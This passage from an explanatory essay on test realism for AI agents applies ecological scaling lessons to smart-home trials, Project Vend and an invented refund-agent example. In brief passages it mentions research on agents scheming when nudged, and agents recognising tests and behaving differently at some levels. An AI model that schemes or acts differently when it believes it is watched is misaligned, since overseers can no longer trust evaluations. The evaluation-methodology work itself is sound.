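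false clearance risk = P(fails in the real home | passes in the simulator)

which is 42/240, or 17.5 per cent, for the camera's view and zero for the final state. The failures on camera were brief. They occurred when the script switched a light off and checked it within a quarter of a second, before the light had gone out. This hardly matters for a lamp, and the researchers chose lights because failures would be harmless. It could matter if an agent switched off a heater and immediately did something that was safe only with the heater off.

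The design passes most of the checks from the tadpole dispute. The commands and timing matched, and the camera was independent of both the simulator and the home's software. Before each session, the researchers checked that the camera could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one. If changing daylight made that impossible, they recorded no verdict instead of counting the trial as agreement. They also reported how many verdicts were missing, because discarding difficult cases can make a test appear very accurate.

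Matching became harder when agents chose the commands. One agent, which planned its actions before carrying them out, performed the expected actions in all 32 of its trials. The camera recorded 12 failures, and again every light reached the right final state. These 12 failures cannot be compared directly with the 42, because the researchers measured the delay from the agent's own last action. Another agent performed the expected actions in only 23 of 32 trials, did something else in 6 and nothing in 3. The researchers reported no failure rate for it. If an agent does different things in the two settings, a difference in the outcome may come from its choices rather than the setting.

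Adding a second simulator did not help find the failures. The two simulators agreed on every trial that both could assess, and the camera showed that they had missed the same failures. The second simulator's clock was too coarse for the shortest delay, so it produced no result for a quarter of the trials. Requiring a pass in both simulators lowered the false clearance rate only slightly, from 30 in 160 to 21 in 120, and only because those trials dropped out. Agreement between two sandboxes is weak evidence if both leave out the same process.

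Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail. They used some trials to estimate failure rates for different kinds of check, then applied those rates to a new arrangement in which a door sensor switched a lamp. In all 11 sessions, these predictions beat a simpler method that ignored what was being checked. But a plain table of each device's past delays beat them in seven of the last eight sessions. Those eight sessions took place on one day, and six had identical results across all 12 trials, so they provide less evidence than eight independent sessions would.

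The failure rates may not apply to other homes. The researchers repeated part of the study in an office and a second home and found no false clearances in the checks they could make, though the cameras there were too slow to detect brief failures. The software at those sites reported a lamp as off only after the lamp had confirmed it, which removed the main source of wrong reports. Testers could learn from the first home that timing needs checking, but they would have to measure the failure rate again in each new home.

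### What trials in real use cost

The risk of harm limits what a trial can test. Zhan and colleagues used lamps because a real gas burner would be too dangerous for an agent to practise on. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic let Claudius browse suppliers' websites but required it to ask a person before buying anything. These safeguards are sensible, but they change the result. If the person stopped nine out of ten bad purchases, the trial would record one tenth of the losses that an unsupervised agent would cause. Testers can recover some of the missing information by also recording what the agent asked to buy.

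Asking for consent affects who takes part. The developers who refused to work without AI probably had the most to gain from it, so a trial of willing participants underestimated its benefit. People who consent also know they are in a trial, and the staff who knew they were dealing with an experimental shopkeeper treated it as a game. A trial can also affect people who have not consented, such as a wholesaler who receives an agent's email. Andon Labs avoided this problem by playing the wholesaler itself, which made the trial somewhat less realistic.

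Trials in real use also tend to have few independent units. The original METR trial had 16 developers, the first phase of Project Vend had one shop, and most of the evidence on lights comes from one home.

Companies may also keep the evidence private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders cannot repeat this assessment the way they can rerun a public sandbox.

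By the time a trial ends, its model may be out of date. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results suggest, it more than triples in six months:

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

METR began its second trial in August 2025 and published its account the following February. Project Vend changed models during its second phase, which kept the shop up to date but made its results harder to interpret. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping the old model in use for a randomly chosen share of the work when a new one arrives. The tester can then measure how much the change of model matters under the same conditions, but some users will get a model that the tester expects to be worse.

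## Choosing how realistic a test must be

Realism takes money and time and can put people at risk, so a tester needs a reason for each realistic detail, based on the claim the test is meant to support. In *Scale effects and extrapolation in ecological experiments*, Englund and Cooper (2003) similarly advise ecologists to define the scale of the question first and base the design on it.

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. All numbers in this example are invented. The shop might make four kinds of claim about the agent, and each needs a different test environment.

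### Four claims about a refund agent

| Claim | Example | What the environment must keep |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do X | It can find an order and pay the correct refund | Whatever makes the task hard, with no shortcuts |
| Agent A is better than agent B | The new version breaks the refund policy less often than the old one | Anything that affects the two versions differently |
| The agent tends to do X | It gives in when a customer argues | The temptation, in a setting that the agent takes for ordinary work |
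| X will happen at a given rate | It will propose a forbidden refund in 2 per cent of decisions | The temptation, the setting and how often each situation arises |

One genuine success can show that an agent is able to do something. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that use one or a few long tasks and rely on close reading of the logs. Most of these tests run in live settings, but some are sandboxed, such as Claude's attempt to play Pokémon. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. If a login page blocks the refund agent, a person can log in for it, and the test can still show that it applies the policy correctly. The same help would invalidate an estimate of how often the agent finishes alone. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the agent might have succeeded with better instructions.

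A tester comparing two agents can leave out anything that affects both equally. If the tester wants to compare only the underlying models, both need to run in the same harness. According to Zhu and colleagues, complete agents can be compared with each using its own harness, as long as both get the same kinds of task, access rules and budget.

Companies that use simulated customers for such comparisons also check the result live. *Screen Before You Serve* describes how Nubank uses its simulator only to screen changes, then confirms the benefits in live tests that compare versions. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that must first pass a simulation and an inspection of its individual decisions. It then serves part of the live traffic while the current agent serves the rest, so a holiday or a price rise affects both. The company mainly measures customer satisfaction. It also tracks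 how often each agent passes a customer to staff, but doesn't automatically count this as a failure because it is sometimes the right decision.

An agent's propensity, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it is capable of, depends heavily on the situation. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents rarely schemed under realistic conditions but were very sensitive to prompts that encouraged them to act independently. It therefore recommends realistic settings with few nudges, and variants that change one factor at a time.

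A single propensity score can mislead because it depends on the mix of situations in the test, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out. Suppose the refund agent gives in to 2 per cent of polite customers and 20 per cent of threatening ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a score of 11 per cent. If only a tenth of the shop's customers make threats, the rate in deployment is 3.8 per cent. The tester can report the two rates separately without knowing the shop's mix of customers, but needs that mix to predict the overall rate.

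Sometimes nobody knows the mix of conditions an agent will meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that deal with other organisations' agents, whose workings are hidden and may change. The less a company knows about these conditions, the more it has to rely on tests of capability. If the refund agent negotiated with unfamiliar agents, the shop might be able to establish only the largest refund the agent could pay, and would have to set the agent's permissions on that basis.

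### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for limiting claims about deployment. The tester lists the dimensions of evidence that a claim *D* depends on, such as timing, containment and network realism. Each dimension *d* gets a grade *e*(*d*) of absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade:

L(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over every dimension *d* that *D* needs

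In one example, an agent does well on sandboxed websites and tools, and someone concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The test has strong records and repeatability but provides no evidence that permission controls would contain the agent in a real account, so support for the conclusion is graded "absent". The result supports only the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox.

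The carbon tests in bottles of lake water were highly repeatable but gave no evidence about the supply of carbon from the air. Anyone applying the rule would have graded their support for a claim about whole lakes as absent, however many bottles the researchers used. But somebody would first have had to think of listing the air supply as a dimension, and the rule does not help people find a process that everyone has overlooked.

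The lowest grade is also a poor guide to how likely a claim is to be true. If a claim needs four independent assumptions, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is only 66 per cent. Backups have the opposite effect, since two independent checks that each miss one forbidden refund in ten would together miss only one in a hundred. Singh and colleagues accept the first limitation, stating that the rule gives no probability of safety and that several strong grades may not be enough together. They deal with backups by restating the claim to depend on the safeguard, which then needs its own evidence.

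The rule is most useful for choosing what to measure next. If a tester has weak evidence about payment delays, another thousand conversations without delays add nothing under the rule. But the rule doesn't account for the size of the effect. If delays could affect only one refund in ten thousand, the shop might reasonably accept weak evidence about them.

### Matching the test to the process

Petersen and colleagues advise ecologists to match the scales of the research question, the organisms and processes, and the experiment. For the refund agent, the tester can start by listing the processes that determine whether a refund is correct.

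| Process | Scale in the shop (invented) | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers argue after a refusal | Up to 10 messages | A customer who persists |
| The payment system confirms a refund | Up to 40 seconds | Realistic delays |
| The agent works on several cases at once | 10 on a quiet day, 80 on a sale day | Overlapping cases |
| Returned goods reach the warehouse | 5 to 10 days | A clock that the tester can move forward |
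| Customers learn which excuses work | Weeks or months | Monitoring in live use |

A test that stops at the end of each conversation cannot show whether the agent refunds goods that never come back. A tester who only wants to know whether the agent understands the written policy can leave the warehouse out of the test.

Petersen and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the least complexity that accurately reproduces the behaviour under study. A tester can look for that minimum by removing one part of a detailed test at a time and checking whether the result changes. This can mislead if one part makes up for another's absence. For example, if the order page and the payment page both warn about duplicate refunds, removing either warning might not change the error rate even if removing both would double it.

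When a test cannot match the real size of a process, the experimenter can sometimes preserve a ratio instead. In this approach, called dimensional analysis, the experimenter finds combinations of quantities whose units cancel, then keeps their values the same in the model and the real system. Englund and Cooper cite a study in which voles and grouse used habitat patches in similar ways when the patches were similar in size relative to each animal's home range.

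Preserving one ratio can require a large distortion elsewhere. For example, a 6-metre marsh tank would need to be 10,000 times less permeable than a 600-metre marsh to hold water as long. Englund and Cooper describe a similar calculation for algae in a tank a tenth as deep as a lake. The water must be ten times as cloudy to fit the same change in light into the shallower depth, and mixing must be 100 times weaker. In the model, the same species would then win the competition for light, but all the species would be denser than in the lake, so researchers could use the tank to predict the winner but not its density.

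The refund tester could use the same method for memory. Suppose the agent's case log grows to 400 pages in deployment and the harness keeps the latest 100. A smaller test could use a 40-page log and keep the latest 10, so the log would still be four times as long as the memory. But a 12-page refund policy would fit in the deployed agent's memory and not in the test agent's, so the test agent would fail for a reason that does not exist in the shop.

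### Bursts and steady workloads

Testers often spread simulated requests evenly over time, but matching the average rate of real requests may not be enough, because timing can also affect the results. In the Maryland tanks, there were more zooplankton when fish came in bursts than when they stayed, and Petersen and colleagues suggest that the zooplankton recovered between visits.

Testing under average conditions gives the average result only if the result varies linearly with the conditions. Suppose the refund agent sometimes confuses two open cases. With a steady 20 open cases, there are 190 pairs it could confuse. If the number of cases instead alternates between 5 and 35, the average is still 20, but the number of pairs alternates between 10 and 595 and averages about 303.

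Bursts were easier on the zooplankton than steady conditions but would probably be harder on this agent, so a steady workload can make a test too hard or too easy. The tester could copy the timing of requests from the shop's records, or run steady and uneven workloads with the same total number of requests to see whether timing matters.

### Deliberately unrealistic experiments

Every experiment leaves something out, so a lack of realism is not enough to discredit one. Its value depends on whether the properties that produce the effect are the same in the experiment and in the system it represents. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish three uses of a model system: standing in directly for another system, screening hypotheses for later testing, and testing a theory. Screening needs only a rough resemblance, since a later experiment will check any hypothesis that looks promising.

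Englund and Cooper call an experiment conceptual if it reproduces a process to test a general idea. A conceptual test of the refund agent might use one order, a two-sentence policy and a customer who asks for a refund the policy forbids. In half the runs, the customer also claims that a staff member has already promised the refund. If the agent pays much more often in those runs, the claim is the cause, because nothing else differs. The test looks nothing like the shop and cannot show how often customers make such claims.

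An effect found in a simple test may disappear in a more realistic one. Srivastava and colleagues describe an experiment on tiny organisms that live in the water-filled leaves of pitcher plants. A theory predicted that a leaf would have the most species when organisms moved between leaves at an intermediate rate. Researchers moved water between leaves with a pipette and found this pattern only when there were no predators. The result supported the proposed mechanism and showed that predators could override it.

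Such small natural habitats are widely used to test theory. In a later review, *Natural microcosms in ecology*, Srivastava, Trzcinski and colleagues judged that 314 of 824 studies had used them as model systems. That figure shows the method is popular, but it doesn't measure how often the results apply to larger habitats.

### Three levels and a small trial

The shop wants to know how often its agent will propose a forbidden refund on a sale day, when it has about 80 open cases. The sandbox cannot run more than 40 at once, so the tester runs the same mix of requests with 10, 20 and 40 open cases. Only the number of open cases changes, so the tester can fit a trend.

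| Open cases | Forbidden refunds proposed, out of 2,000 decisions (invented) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 2.8% |
| 40 | 4.0% |

With *n* open cases, two simple curves fit these results closely:

rate = 2.0 × √(*n*/10) per cent

rate = 1.4 + 0.066*n* per cent

For 80 cases, the first predicts 5.7 per cent and the second 6.7 per cent. The tester writes down both predictions before the trial.

On the next sale day the shop receives 6,600 refund requests and sends a random 600 to the agent. A person approves each refund before the shop pays it, and the tester records the agent's proposal. The agent proposes a forbidden refund in 66 cases, or 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 13.5 per cent. Both predictions were too low, and chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

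Judging by the logs, the errors had two causes. In 38 cases, or 6.3 per cent, the agent confused two customers' orders, which is close to what the curves predicted. In the other 28, a customer falsely claimed that a member of staff had promised the refund, which no simulated customer had ever done. The trend was therefore about right for the errors that the sandbox could produce, but it did not account for a cause that was missing from the sandbox.

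Zhu and colleagues regard controlled and live tests as complementary. In the refund example, the sandbox measured the effect of the number of open cases, and the live trial revealed the false promises. But one kind of test is sometimes enough. A sandbox alone can show that an agent has a capability, and a large live trial alone can measure a common, harmless error. Even when both are used, their results don't always strengthen each other.

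Researchers who test robots have a way to measure how much a simulation adds to a live trial. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines many simulated runs with a few cases that researchers run both in simulation and in reality. As *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) explains, the live results correct the simulation's systematic error:

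estimate = average of the simulation-only runs + average of (live result − simulated result) in the paired cases

The shop can do this by recreating all 6,600 requests in the sandbox with 40 open cases. The sandboxed agent proposes forbidden refunds in 4.2 per cent of the 6,000 requests that were not in the trial, and in 4.0 per cent of the 600 that were. The correction is 11.0 − 4.0, or 7.0 points. Adding it to 4.2 per cent gives an estimate of 11.2 per cent.

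The 6,000 extra runs add only about as much precision as 60 more live cases would. The live and sandboxed agents made an error on the same request only 18 times, so the margin of error falls only from 2.5 points for the trial alone to 2.4. Combining sandboxed and live tests in this way improves precision only if their results on the same cases are related. If the sandbox did not predict individual live results at all, including it would make the estimate less precise.

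The method also requires the live cases to be a random sample of the cases the estimate covers. The shop drew its random sample from this sale day only, so the margin of error doesn't account for differences between sale days.

Before testing, the shop decided to let the agent pay refunds without approval only if it proposed forbidden ones less than 3 per cent of the time. The agent clearly exceeds that limit on sale days. Its sandbox rate for quiet days was 2.0 per cent, which is under the limit, but the true rate would be about 6.7 per cent if customers invent promises as often on quiet days as on sale days. The shop should keep human approval on all days, add false promises to the sandbox, and run a new trial once the agent handles them better.

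The shop could also make the payment system reject any refund that the order record does not allow. It would then need to test whether that check works, and the agent's own error rate would matter less. Singh and colleagues allow this kind of restated claim. The check must read the original order record, because if it used the agent's notes, the same confusion between customers could mislead both the agent and the check.

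### When not to extrapolate the trend

A trend becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the tested range. The two curves for the refund agent both fit the three results, and they differ by 1 percentage point at 80 open cases. At 640 open cases, one curve gives 16 per cent and the other more than 40, and the three results cannot show which is right.

A process can also have a threshold. Suppose the agent's harness waits 30 seconds for the payment system and then tries again. Tests with delays of 5, 10 and 20 seconds would produce no duplicate refunds, and a smooth curve fitted to those results would predict none at 40 seconds. In the shop, a 40-second delay could make the agent issue the refund twice. The tester could find the threshold by reading the harness's settings or by testing longer delays.

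In ecology, the direction of an effect often depends on the scale of the experiment. Englund and Cooper examined 22 responses of plankton to nutrients or predators in containers of different sizes. In 6 of them, the effect changed sign with size, for example from an increase to a decrease. Another 10 depended moderately or strongly on size. The ranking of two agents can reverse in the same way. If a second refund agent had error rates of 1.5, 2.6 and 5.0 per cent with 10, 20 and 40 open cases, it would do better than the first agent with 10 or 20 cases and worse with 40.

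A trend across levels of realism cannot reveal the effect of a process that is missing at every level tested. Englund and Cooper describe streams in Michigan where one species of caddisfly, an insect whose larvae graze on algae, dominated its competitors. When a parasite reduced its numbers throughout whole streams, several other caddisfly species appeared. Small experiments that removed the dominant species had not shown this effect, probably because the rare species were absent from the test areas and could not reach them. More experiments of the same kind would have missed it too.

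A trend that matches a prediction may still have a different cause. Another study in Englund and Cooper's review tested predatory stoneflies in stream channels from 0.4 to 25 metres long. The predators reduced their prey less in longer channels, as researchers expected if some prey were escaping from the short ones. But the same trend appeared when barriers prevented escape, so something else must have contributed. The refund tester could make a similar check by giving each case its own log. If errors still rose with the number of open cases, confusion between entries in a shared log could not fully explain the increase, and the tester would have no good reason to expect the trend to continue at 80.

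The levels must also differ only in the way the tester intends. More realistic audits tended to drift from the scenes their testers had specified, and an agent may recognise a test at one level but not at another. Either problem could produce a trend that isn't caused by the number of open cases. The tester should therefore check at each level that the agent met customers asking for forbidden refunds, and rerun the test at every level whenever the model or harness changes.
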